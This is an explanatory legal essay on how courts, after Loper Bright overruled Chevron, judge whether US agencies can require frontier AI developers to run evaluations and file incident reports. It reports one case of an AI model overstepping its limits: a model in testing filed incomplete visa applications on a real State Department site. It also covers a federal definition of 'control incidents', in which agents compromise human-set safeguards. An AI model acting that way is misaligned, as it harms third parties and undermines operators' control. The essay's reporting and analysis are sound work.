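# Judicial deference and agency power to require AI evaluations and incident reports under statutes that do not mention them

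## How an agency comes to fill a gap, and what changed in 2024

Congress creates each US federal agency by statute, and the agency has only the powers that statutes give it. Those statutes set its subject (such as air pollution or medicines), its purpose and its tools, which may include writing binding rules, demanding records and imposing penalties. Statutes stay in force for decades and legislators cannot foresee much, so agencies regularly meet problems that their statutes do not address. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts often accepted an agency's own view of whether it could act on such a problem, as long as that view was reasonable. Since June 2024, courts have had to decide that question for themselves.

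No general federal statute requires developers of frontier models (AI models at or near the highest current capability) to report incidents or to evaluate their models, which means testing what the models can do and how they behave. An agency that wants to impose these duties has to find its authority in an older law that grants it broad powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase that *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) traces to 1938.

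Two U.S. House bills from 2026 would change this, but both were still bills that summer. The *FRONTIER Act* would create federal oversight of frontier AI, and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one enacted law on August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

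### From statute to rule

Agencies make most binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a draft and names the statute it relies on. Anyone may send comments. The agency considers them, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The final rule has the force of law. A company that objects can sue, and very often its first argument is that Congress never gave the agency the power to make the rule.

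Under section 706 of the APA (U.S. Code, *Scope of review*, 2011), the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law" and interpret statutory provisions. It must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", that is "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations", or that was taken without a required procedure.

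So a court can strike down a rule on two grounds. The first is that the agency lacked the power to make it, which is a question of law. The second is that the agency had the power but used it badly, for instance by ignoring the evidence in front of it, and here the court checks only whether the agency acted unreasonably. The long fight over deference concerns the first ground.

### Chevron and the meaning of "stationary source"

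For forty years the leading authority was the Supreme Court's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), a case about air pollution permits. In 1977 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act so that states with substandard air had to require permits for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. A factory may contain dozens of boilers and furnaces, and the question was whether each of them is a source or the whole factory is one. If each boiler is a source, a company that replaces one may need a permit with stringent conditions, but if the whole factory is one source, the company can replace the boiler without that permit as long as the plant's total emissions do not rise.

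In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled out the plant-wide reading for these states. In October 1981, under a new administration, it reversed itself and let them adopt that reading, which treats a plant as though a single "bubble" enclosed all its equipment. Environmental groups challenged the 1981 rule and won in the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges found no answer in the statute's text or legislative history, so they reasoned from its purpose and concluded that the bubble was inappropriate in a programme meant to improve the air.

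The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, with six Justices participating. Once the lower court had concluded that Congress had not chosen a definition, it should not have chosen one itself. Justice Stevens set out two steps. A court first uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask "whether Congress has directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If Congress has, both the court and the agency must follow its answer. If the statute is "silent or ambiguous" on the question, the court asks only whether the agency's answer is permissible, even if the judges would have reached a different one. The Court upheld the bubble as a reasonable way to balance economic growth against cleaner air, and it did not count EPA's change of position against the agency.

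The phrase "silent or ambiguous" put a missing provision and an unclear word in the same category, and courts gave the agency the benefit of the doubt on both.

The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists three assumptions behind Chevron deference: that ambiguity in a statute signals a choice by Congress to let the agency interpret it, that agencies know more than courts about the statutes they administer, and that agencies are politically accountable and so have the better claim to make policy. Deference generally applied only when an agency had the power to make rules with the force of law and had used that power, and the Supreme Court withheld it on questions of deep economic and political significance. Federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 decisions by the time the Supreme Court overruled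 it, although the Supreme Court itself had not deferred under it since 2016.

### What the Court decided in 2024

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by a six-Justice majority in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which decided two cases that herring-fishing companies had brought over the cost of carrying observers on their boats. Courts must now use their independent judgment to decide whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has one best reading, which a court finds as it would if no agency were involved. He rejected the earlier view that a statute could have a range of acceptable readings, writing that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

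Roberts's main argument came from section 706, in which Congress told courts to decide "all" relevant questions of law. The same section prescribes lenient review of an agency's fact-finding and policy choices, but not of its answers to questions of law. Roberts wrote that this ruled out *Chevron*'s first assumption. A law may be unclear because its drafters never thought of the problem or could not agree on an answer, and neither is evidence that they wanted an agency to settle it. Courts also regularly interpret unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency, and they do not conclude that the law has no answer.

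The decision therefore rests on a statute, the APA. The fishing companies had also argued that deference was unconstitutional, but the majority did not address that argument, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Justice Thomas addressed it in a separate opinion. He would have held that *Chevron* took judicial power from the courts and gave it to the executive, whatever a statute provides. Because the majority relied on a statute, Congress can amend the APA or write a deference clause into a particular law. Bullock thought before the ruling that Congress could probably restore *Chevron* outright, which Justice Thomas's view would not allow. The majority also left earlier *Chevron* rulings in place, so the bubble rule remains lawful, and a challenger cannot reopen a case that an agency won under *Chevron* just by objecting to *Chevron*.

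Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justice Sotomayor and, in only one of the two cases, Justice Jackson. She argued that Congress knows its statutes will contain gaps and ambiguities, and would usually rather have the responsible agency resolve them than a court. One of her main reasons was expertise. For example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates any "protein" under one statute, and someone has to decide whether a polymer of alpha amino acids qualifies. The agency has scientists who can discuss that, and she did not know many judges who would feel confident trying. Her other main reason was accountability. Congress once ordered the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, and someone has to decide how many sightseeing flights that allows. She argued that such decisions trade off competing goods and should be made by agencies, which answer to a President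 who answers to voters, rather than by judges, who answer to nobody for them. She now expected courts to have the commanding role in deciding such questions as "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

Bullock had similarly argued a month earlier that the two best policy arguments for deference, an agency's technical knowledge and its ability to react faster than Congress, are strongest for a technology that experts understand poorly and that keeps behaving in unexpected ways.

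Roberts replied that a question about what a statute means is a legal question even when it is technical, and that judges can draw on the agency's experience and everyone else's arguments to answer it. He added that Congress may leave policy decisions to agencies, and that courts must then respect Congress's choice to do so.

Kagan seems to have the stronger reading of section 706's text. A judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable has also, in a sense, decided a question of law, and the majority conceded in a footnote that the section does not expressly call for review from scratch. The majority's case depends on the historical claim that in 1946 everyone took independent judgment by courts for granted, and the two sides read the precedents of the 1940s in opposite ways. But Kagan's argument from expertise supports AI oversight less than it might appear to. Each of her examples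 involves a word already in the statute, applied by an agency whose power over the general subject nobody doubted. An agency that wants to order AI testing under a law that does not mention AI has a harder case to make, because its expertise in AI does not show that Congress gave it that power.

Much about the new regime remains unsettled. Almost two years later, Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, still asked whether "independent judgment" means review entirely from scratch, how much weight an agency's view should get, and how courts should police the discretion that Congress does give agencies. Mulvey was one of the fishing companies' lawyers, so he was not raising these questions out of a wish to restore *Chevron*.

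### Silence, ambiguity and delegation

With *Chevron* gone, courts have to separate three situations that its second step let them run together.

A statute has a gap, or is silent, where it does not address a matter. For example, the fisheries statute in *Loper Bright* lets regulators put observers on boats but has no provision on whether the Atlantic herring fleet must pay for them.

A statute is ambiguous when its words can have more than one meaning. For example, Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In a case that Bullock describes, manufacturers argued that a three-horsepower motor was not small. A federal court found the phrase unclear and upheld the Department's rule because its reading was reasonable. A court today would have to decide whether the best reading of "small" includes a three-horsepower motor.

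A delegation is a grant of power to decide. Under one federal law, companies in the nuclear industry must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left the Commission to define that phrase by regulation. The Supreme Court cited this law in *Loper Bright* as an example of an express delegation. Congress can also delegate more loosely, by empowering an agency to "fill up the details" of a scheme or by telling it to regulate where that is "appropriate" or "reasonable".

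A court that finds a delegation still interprets the statute itself. It concludes that the best reading lets the agency choose, identifies the limits of that choice, and checks that the agency's decision is reasoned and falls within them. The agency then has much of the freedom it had under *Chevron*, but only because Congress granted it. Ambiguity no longer counts as such a grant, although a statute that does not mention a particular measure may still contain a general power broad enough to cover it.

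### Five duties, as a test

An invented rule makes the problem concrete. Suppose that an agency, relying on a statute that does not mention AI, orders every developer of frontier models to do the following:

1. Notify the government of a large training run.
2. Hand over the results of tests it has already run.
3. Run tests that the agency prescribes.
4. Report serious incidents within 72 hours. An incident here means that a model caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside the limits set for it.
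5. Pay for an outside evaluator.

The demands get more intrusive down the list. The first is for a short notice about something the developer already knows. The second still requires no new work, but it exposes documents that the developer may regard as trade secrets or that show weaknesses in its product. With the third, the agency starts to direct what happens inside the laboratory, and the developer must supply the staff and computing time.

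The fourth duty ranks higher because it lasts for as long as anyone uses the developer's models, although it looks less burdensome by comparison and someone could reasonably swap the two. The developer has to monitor the models throughout, judge under a deadline what counts as serious, and report its own failures to an authority that may punish it for them. The fifth duty requires the company to admit an outsider and cover the cost.

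The legal difficulty probably rises with the burden, though not evenly. An agency with a clear power to collect information has a fair argument for imposing the first two duties. Using that power to justify an order to run new experiments or hire someone is much harder.

### The order of a court's questions

A court hearing a challenge to a rule like this has roughly six questions to answer. Judges do not always take them in order, and one who thinks the agency has claimed far too much power may start with the fifth and stop there.

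1. Is there an action to review? Under the APA courts normally review only final agency action, a completed decision with legal consequences. A programme that developers join voluntarily may never produce one.
2. What does the text mean? The court looks for the single best reading, and for many challenges this settles the case.
3. Did Congress delegate discretion? If it did, the court's task shifts from choosing the answer to policing the limits of the agency's choice.
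4. What weight does the agency's view deserve? Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a Supreme Court decision of 1944, it gets as much as its care, reasoning and consistency can earn by persuasion.
5. Is the claimed power too large? Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorization from Congress.
6. Was the choice reasoned? An agency with ample authority can still lose here, if it overlooked an important part of the problem or cannot explain why it chose 72 hours.

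## Identifying what the government has done and whether a court can review it

A developer that objects to a federal demand about AI has to show a court what, in law, the government has done. Officials can ask for the same incident report in several ways:

- An agency makes a binding rule when it uses a power from Congress to set a general requirement for the future, like the invented rule with the five duties.
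- It issues an order when it decides what one named party must do.
- It publishes guidance to explain how it reads the law or what it recommends. Guidance has no legal force of its own.
- It runs a voluntary programme when companies may join or decline at no legal cost.
- An official makes an informal demand by telling companies, in a statement or an interview, what the government expects of them, without using any legal power to require it.

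In the second half of 2026, federal officials who wanted information from frontier AI companies relied mostly on voluntary programmes, guidance and informal demands.

### Finality and standing

A suit under the APA normally requires final agency action. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

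In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), EPA told an Idaho couple that their building lot was a protected wetland and ordered them to restore it. The potential penalties grew every day, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the couple could sue immediately. In *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff wrote that calls made with a certain kind of telemarketing software fell under the Commission's robocall rule. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed an industry group's lawsuit because staff advice did not commit the Commission itself. A court may therefore be unable to review an official letter, even if it declares an industry's practice illegal.

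The action must also come from an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA. Courts can still hear constitutional challenges to his actions and can review what agencies do on his orders. White House bodies that only advise him are generally not agencies under the APA either.

Finally, the company needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the government's act caused and that a court could remedy. A developer that must run prescribed tests can point to the cost of staff and computing time, but one that turned down an invitation to participate usually has no such injury.

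For the same reason, an agency needs little statutory power to run a truly voluntary programme. It needs authority to spend money and staff time on the programme, but not to command anybody, so a court has no command to measure against the best reading of a statute. The drawback for the government is that a developer can leave whenever it likes. If an agency starts withholding permits from companies that decline, though, the programme is no longer voluntary, and those companies have both an injury and an act to challenge.

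### The June order and the September Accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. He gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", a label that the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies based on classified tests of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer helps the government select. The public may not get the model until well after that limited release.

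Trump named no particular statute as his authority, only the Constitution and the laws of the United States, which is probably enough for an invitation. Section 3(c) also rules out reading the framework as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer concerns permission to develop or release a model and does not mention incident reports or test results. It also limits only what officials can derive from that section of the order, so an agency with power under a statute to require reports would keep that power.

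The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. On legislation, the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

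Here the companies made the promises, and no agency imposed a duty on them. The nearest legal risk that Crowell & Moring identify comes from antitrust law, because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord may still produce something close to the fifth duty, an outside evaluator paid for by the developer. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies told the government in December that they would set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They wanted the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

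### The demand for immediate disclosure

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence" or SI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

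The Force had an incident to deal with within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form but went to the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed.

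The Force responded with a statement to the whole industry that developers had to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The Force did not say how it would check compliance or name a sanction, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Anadolu and Axios. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning to companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

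Neither account identifies a statute behind the demand. Kupor came closest in an October 12 interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said that developers must test their products before release and notify the government of problems, and he pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. But product-liability law mainly makes companies liable for harm their products have caused. It does not generally require them to notify the federal government, let alone immediately. In another interview, Kupor said that the Force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* adds that legal experts expect difficulty applying product-liability and anti-hacking laws whose drafters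 did not have AI models in mind.

The Force's own conduct also suggests that no reporting duty existed yet. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. Stan, citing Bloomberg, relays a White House account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later Clayton said that "we're requiring frontier labs" to address any harms, but the MeriTalk (2026) article that quoted him described mandatory reporting as something the Force was still considering.

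So the October demand probably had no legal basis of its own. Some of the Force's leaders run bodies with statutory powers, such as the FTC, which can investigate and sue companies. But the FTC has to use those powers itself, under its own statute and procedures, and neither Ferguson's seat on a White House panel nor a charter can give the panel those powers. No one has identified a law that a developer would have broken by ignoring the demand, although a developer that sells to the Pentagon might hesitate to refuse its chief technology officer.

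The same weakness makes the demand hard to challenge. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Force as "a group of advisers". If that is right, a court would probably find that the Force is not an agency and that the demand has no legal consequences, and perhaps that the company has suffered no injury. This is troubling because the government can press companies hardest where it has the least legal authority and still avoid judicial review.

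### The voluntary practices and the "control incident"

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, part of the Commerce Department), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). All three agencies have statutory functions. The document contains ten practices, which the agencies call voluntary, for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents.

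The agencies' main contribution to the law may be their definition of an "SI control incident." One occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves because an outsider fed it malicious instructions. Hoefer points out that the visa applications look like a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

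According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask developers to first meet their existing legal reporting duties, such as those for cybersecurity incidents, and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA. Three federal agencies thus treated reports of this second kind as optional about a week after the Force had called notification a duty. The document is also expressly not legal or compliance guidance.

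A court would probably find that the agencies had finished the document but that it had no legal consequences. The National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A developer might then lose a negligence case partly because it ignored a voluntary practice. But its liability would come from negligence law, and courts do not usually find that such indirect effects make an agency's document final.

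An agency could turn the October demand into a reviewable action in three ways. The most straightforward is to adopt a reporting rule with penalties through notice and comment, perhaps borrowing the definition of a control incident. The agency could instead bring a case against a developer that reported late, claiming that the delay violated an existing law. The developer could then argue in its defence that the law imposes no such duty. Less openly, the agency could call the practices voluntary while its staff treat any departure from them as a violation. Courts have sometimes reviewed guidance that an agency described as voluntary but applied as though it were binding. In all three cases the agency would need a statute that supports the duty.

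### Reporting and liability since October

By early December the Force had not produced a binding reporting requirement. Michael is responsible for designing the reporting process. CNA reported that at a November 12 meeting he described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. The Force also has a report due in February 2027.

The Justice Department has set up its own group, announced on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a body that will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, act as the department's main contact with the Force, and develop guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. The group organises the use of existing powers and creates no duty for developers.

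On liability, the Force seems to have moved from threats to inducements at the November meeting, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying an unnamed official's account to Bloomberg, reports that the Force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA, citing an administration statement, similarly reports that the Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward without fear of legal consequences. The claim that relief would go to victims of attacks is therefore better supported,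 and a developer cannot safely assume that it would cover harm caused by its own model.

Either way, the Force only made a recommendation to agencies. If an agency followed it by announcing that it would stop enforcing some requirement for a year, that would raise a different question. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an investigative arm of Congress, had already faced that question in May.

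### When a press release is a rule

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls on advanced chips and model weights, and would not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for disapproving rules.

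GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) finds that the decision not to enforce, announced in the press release, was a rule, but that the planned rescission was not yet one because it was only the start of a process. In deciding not to enforce, Commerce had made a statement that applied to everyone under the export regulations, looked to the future and put a policy into effect, which is roughly how the APA defines a rule. The decision was not provisional, because Commerce had set no comment period and published no draft.

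Commerce objected that it had taken no final agency action under the *Bennett* test, which the court had applied in *Soundboard*. GAO answered that the test determines when a private party may sue under the APA, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns Congress's oversight of agencies. The Act uses the APA's definition of a "rule" but not its conditions for a lawsuit. GAO still looked for a completed decision, and it checked whether the policy substantially affected outsiders, because the Act exempts procedural rules that lack such an effect. A challenger in court would also have needed to satisfy *Bennett*, show standing, and overcome the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

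GAO's examples help classify an act. It had earlier found that a press statement was a rule when the credit union regulator used it to drop a requirement to report certain fee income. It had found that draft NIST guidance, on which the agency was still taking comments, was not a rule. It had also found that a Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally was not a rule, because immigration law and its penalties stayed the same.

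By this reasoning, a blanket 12-month exemption from an existing reporting rule would probably count as a rule under the Act. The October demand resembles a rule in some respects, since it addressed all developers and concerned future conduct. But GAO stressed that Commerce had used its own statutory authority and had not merely passed on a presidential decision, and the Force has no comparable authority. The Force's February report should also fall outside the Act. In June, GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce* (2026) that a Commerce report making recommendations to the President about copper imports was not a rule.

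A GAO decision does not invalidate an agency's action, and the Act largely keeps courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with it. The law firm Pillsbury warned after the May decision that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Exporters were therefore still subject to a rule that the agency had promised not to enforce.

### Who may contest an agency's reading, and when

If an agency adopts a binding reporting rule, two recent Supreme Court decisions, both decided 6–3, make it harder for the agency ever to treat its reading of the statute as settled.

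In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued McKesson, a medical supplier, under a federal law against unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission issued an order declaring that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The lower courts treated this reading as binding. Under the Hobbs Act, only a federal appeals court can hear a direct challenge to such an order, and the challenger must bring it within 60 days. The Supreme Court held that the trial court still had to interpret the fax law for itself, with appropriate respect for the Commission's view. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought that the trial court could not do this because the appeals courts have exclusive power to determine whether an order is valid.

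A developer that let a 60-day deadline pass could therefore still dispute the agency's reading of the statute if the agency sued it for a late incident report. But the party that escaped the agency's reading in *McLaughlin* was a private plaintiff suing a company, so an agency cannot always protect a company from private suits by reading a law narrowly. Congress can bar these later challenges, but only expressly, as it has in parts of environmental law.

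*Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) concerns when a party can challenge a rule directly. The Federal Reserve had capped debit-card fees in 2011. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and joined a lawsuit in 2021 arguing that the cap was too high. The general deadline for suing the government is six years. The Court held that, for an APA claim, the six years start on the day the rule injures the plaintiff, even if the agency published the rule long before. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that new companies could now challenge old rules indefinitely.

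This matters more in frontier AI than in most industries because many of the companies are young. If an agency issued a reporting rule in 2027, a developer that was founded and became subject to the rule in 2035 could sue until about 2041. Congress can prevent that by writing a fixed deadline into the statute that authorises the rule, as it has done for many agencies. Even then, a developer facing a civil enforcement suit could rely on *McLaughlin* to dispute the agency's reading of the statute, unless Congress had also expressly barred that argument.

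## Deciding whether silence leaves the agency any power

A developer challenging a duty in court will usually point out that Congress never mentioned it. The agency will usually answer that Congress didn't need to, because it granted a broader power that covers the duty. The judge then has to work out what the omission means. Congress may have withheld the power on purpose, or it may have thought that a general grant already covered the duty. Often nobody in Congress thought about it.

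### How judges read an omission

Judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words Congress did use. They also look at the statute's structure, since another provision may show how much power Congress meant to give the agency, and at its history, such as earlier versions of the law. They also rely on canons, rules of thumb about how legislators write. The canon that most threatens agencies' claims to power is that when Congress lists some items of a kind, it probably meant to leave out the rest.

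In July 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to a list with only one item. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections and bargaining, ruled in 2011 that a company taking over a business and most of its workers must bargain with the existing union for up to a year. During that time nobody may challenge the union's majority. The Board therefore refused to consider a hospital's evidence that most workers in each of five bargaining units rejected their union. The appeals court at first upheld the Board's rule as reasonable. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Loper Bright*, and a new panel struck the rule down two to one.

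The labour statute gives employees the right to bargain through representatives "of their own choosing" and makes a union's status depend on majority support. Congress created one period in which nobody can test that support, the 12 months after a valid election. Writing for the majority in *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, Rao (2026) inferred that the Board could not create another. The Board argued that its rule served the statute's goal of industrial peace, but Rao answered that Congress had already decided how to pursue that goal, partly by protecting workers' freedom to choose.

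The Board faced more than a silent statute, though, because its rule suspended rights that Congress had written into law. An agency that wants AI incident reports may avoid that conflict, since its statute may give developers no right to withhold them, but it would still have to find a grant of power to require them.

### What a delegation looks like

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave examples of three ways a statute can delegate power to an agency. It can let the agency define a term, let it fill in the details, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

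Congress let the Secretary of Labor define some terms in federal wage law, including those in an exemption for some workers who provide companionship to elderly or infirm clients. In September 2024, the federal appeals court in New Orleans relied on similar words in *Mayfield v. U.S. Department of Labor* to hold that the department could include a minimum salary when it defined which white-collar employees are exempt from overtime pay.

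The nuclear defect law that the Court also cited comes closest to the fourth duty, reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. But Congress created the duty to report nuclear defects, whereas an agency whose statute requires no reports would have to create the duty as well as define what must be reported.

An agency can "fill up the details", a phrase the Court took from an 1825 case, only if the statute sets up a scheme with details to fill. If a statute already requires companies to report accidents, a 72-hour deadline and a standard form are details, but an order to hire an outside evaluator probably isn't.

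Flexible statutory wording gives an agency discretion but also limits it. One of the Court's examples of such wording was a law that requires EPA to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that EPA misapplied that law by refusing to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate. An agency with power to require "appropriate" testing of AI models could choose among testing methods, but it would probably have to consider each method's cost to the developer.

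Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) that none of the laws on the Court's list uses a set formula to delegate power. An agency therefore doesn't need to find the word "delegate" in its statute.

An agency can also lose by exceeding a delegation it does have. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from Congress's workplace-rights office (OCWR), describes a case that the railway Union Pacific won on this ground. The regulator had discretion to set rates, but the way it set them exceeded that discretion.

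### Who pays for the observer

A careful judge could decide the herring dispute behind *Loper Bright* either way. Congress let regulators put observers on boats and required three groups to cover the cost: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programmes, and boats in the North Pacific, where many of the largest fishing companies operate. It capped the fees for the last two groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch.

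Congress included no such terms for Atlantic herring boats, and at one point the government paid for all the observers the regional plan required. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a rule that aimed to put observers on half the trips by certain boats. When the service required an observer but did not send one at government expense, the boat's owner had to hire one. The service estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and reduce the owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent.

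The fishing companies argued that Congress knew how to make boats pay and had chosen not to do so here. Judge Walker accepted that argument in 2022, dissenting from the appeals court's decision for the government. (He later cast the second vote for Rao's opinion in the hospital case.) The Supreme Court never decided whether the companies were right. It had agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*, and after overruling *Chevron* it sent both herring cases back.

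The government won the first ruling when the dispute returned to court. In July 2025, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, Judge Smith, a trial judge in Rhode Island, upheld the rule without deferring to the agency. He started from what an appeals court had called the "default norm", that a business bears the cost of complying with a lawful regulation. The companies accepted that the government could send observers, so on this view they also had to pay for them.

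Another clause lets fishery plans include other measures "necessary and appropriate for the conservation and management of the fishery". Smith found that Congress had used it to delegate broad discretion, within limits that include the statute's ten national standards. He also noted that Congress had authorised penalties for boat owners who fail to make required payments for observers. The companies argued that those penalties applied only to foreign vessels, but Smith found no such limit in the text.

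His reading is reasonable, though he did not discuss the fee caps, which may be the companies' best evidence. It would be odd for Congress to protect some of the largest fishing companies with a cap and leave smaller boats with none. The government can answer that the national standards also protect herring boats, since one requires regulators to minimise costs where practicable. That requirement is much looser than a cap of two or three percent.

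The companies appealed, and their appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports them. The other herring case was also unresolved in May 2026, when *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, described the arguments. In that case, the government argues that the power to require observers includes the power to decide how to fund them. It relies on the "necessary and appropriate" clause only as an alternative.

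The agency may end the dispute before the judges do. Yachnin (2026) reported in *NOAA Fisheries wants to ditch Atlantic herring monitors* that the head of the fisheries service wrote to the regional council on May 1 to press for a rollback of the programme. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, where one of the companies' lawyers works, notes that the letter relied on an executive order about the seafood industry and did not mention the end of *Chevron*.

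The fifth duty, paying for an outside evaluator, would be harder to defend than the herring rule, because Congress had expressly allowed observers on boats and left open only who would pay them. A statute written without AI in mind will rarely provide for private evaluators. The agency would have to justify the evaluator's presence before it could invoke the norm that businesses pay for compliance. A power to inspect a company's premises would help a little, but it normally allows the government to send its own inspectors, not to make the company hire a private one.

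### Rules that are "necessary"

Many regulatory statutes contain a clause that lets the agency make rules "necessary" to carry them out. If such a clause delegates broad discretion, a court could ask only whether the rule is reasonable, and agencies have lost much less power since 2024 than they feared.

A Supreme Court precedent supports this view. In *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973), the Court upheld a Federal Reserve rule that made sellers disclose the terms of a sale whenever the buyer could pay in more than four instalments. The rule was meant to stop sellers from avoiding the lending law by hiding interest in the price. The Court said that a rule under a general clause of this kind is valid if it is reasonably related to the purposes of the statute. *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Mourning*, and its examples of delegation include the phrase "appropriate and necessary".

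The objection is that these clauses are too common to give agencies so much power. If every one of them let an agency adopt any measure related to the purposes of its statute, courts would seldom need to look for a best reading, and the deference that the Court had just abolished would in effect return. In the Rhode Island appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce First Circuit* (2026) argues that *Loper Bright* and the APA require courts to fix the boundaries of a delegation, and that the Constitution requires them to rein in excessive delegations. Smith had agreed with the companies that the fisheries clause does not let the government do whatever it wants at sea, but he thought their reading would effectively delete the clause.

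The agency's power depends heavily on what the rules must be necessary for. The fisheries clause refers to a practical goal, conserving and managing a fishery, and leaves regulators room to find new ways of reaching it. A clause about rules necessary "to carry out this Act" refers back to the rest of the statute, so an agency that invokes it has to name the provision it is carrying out.

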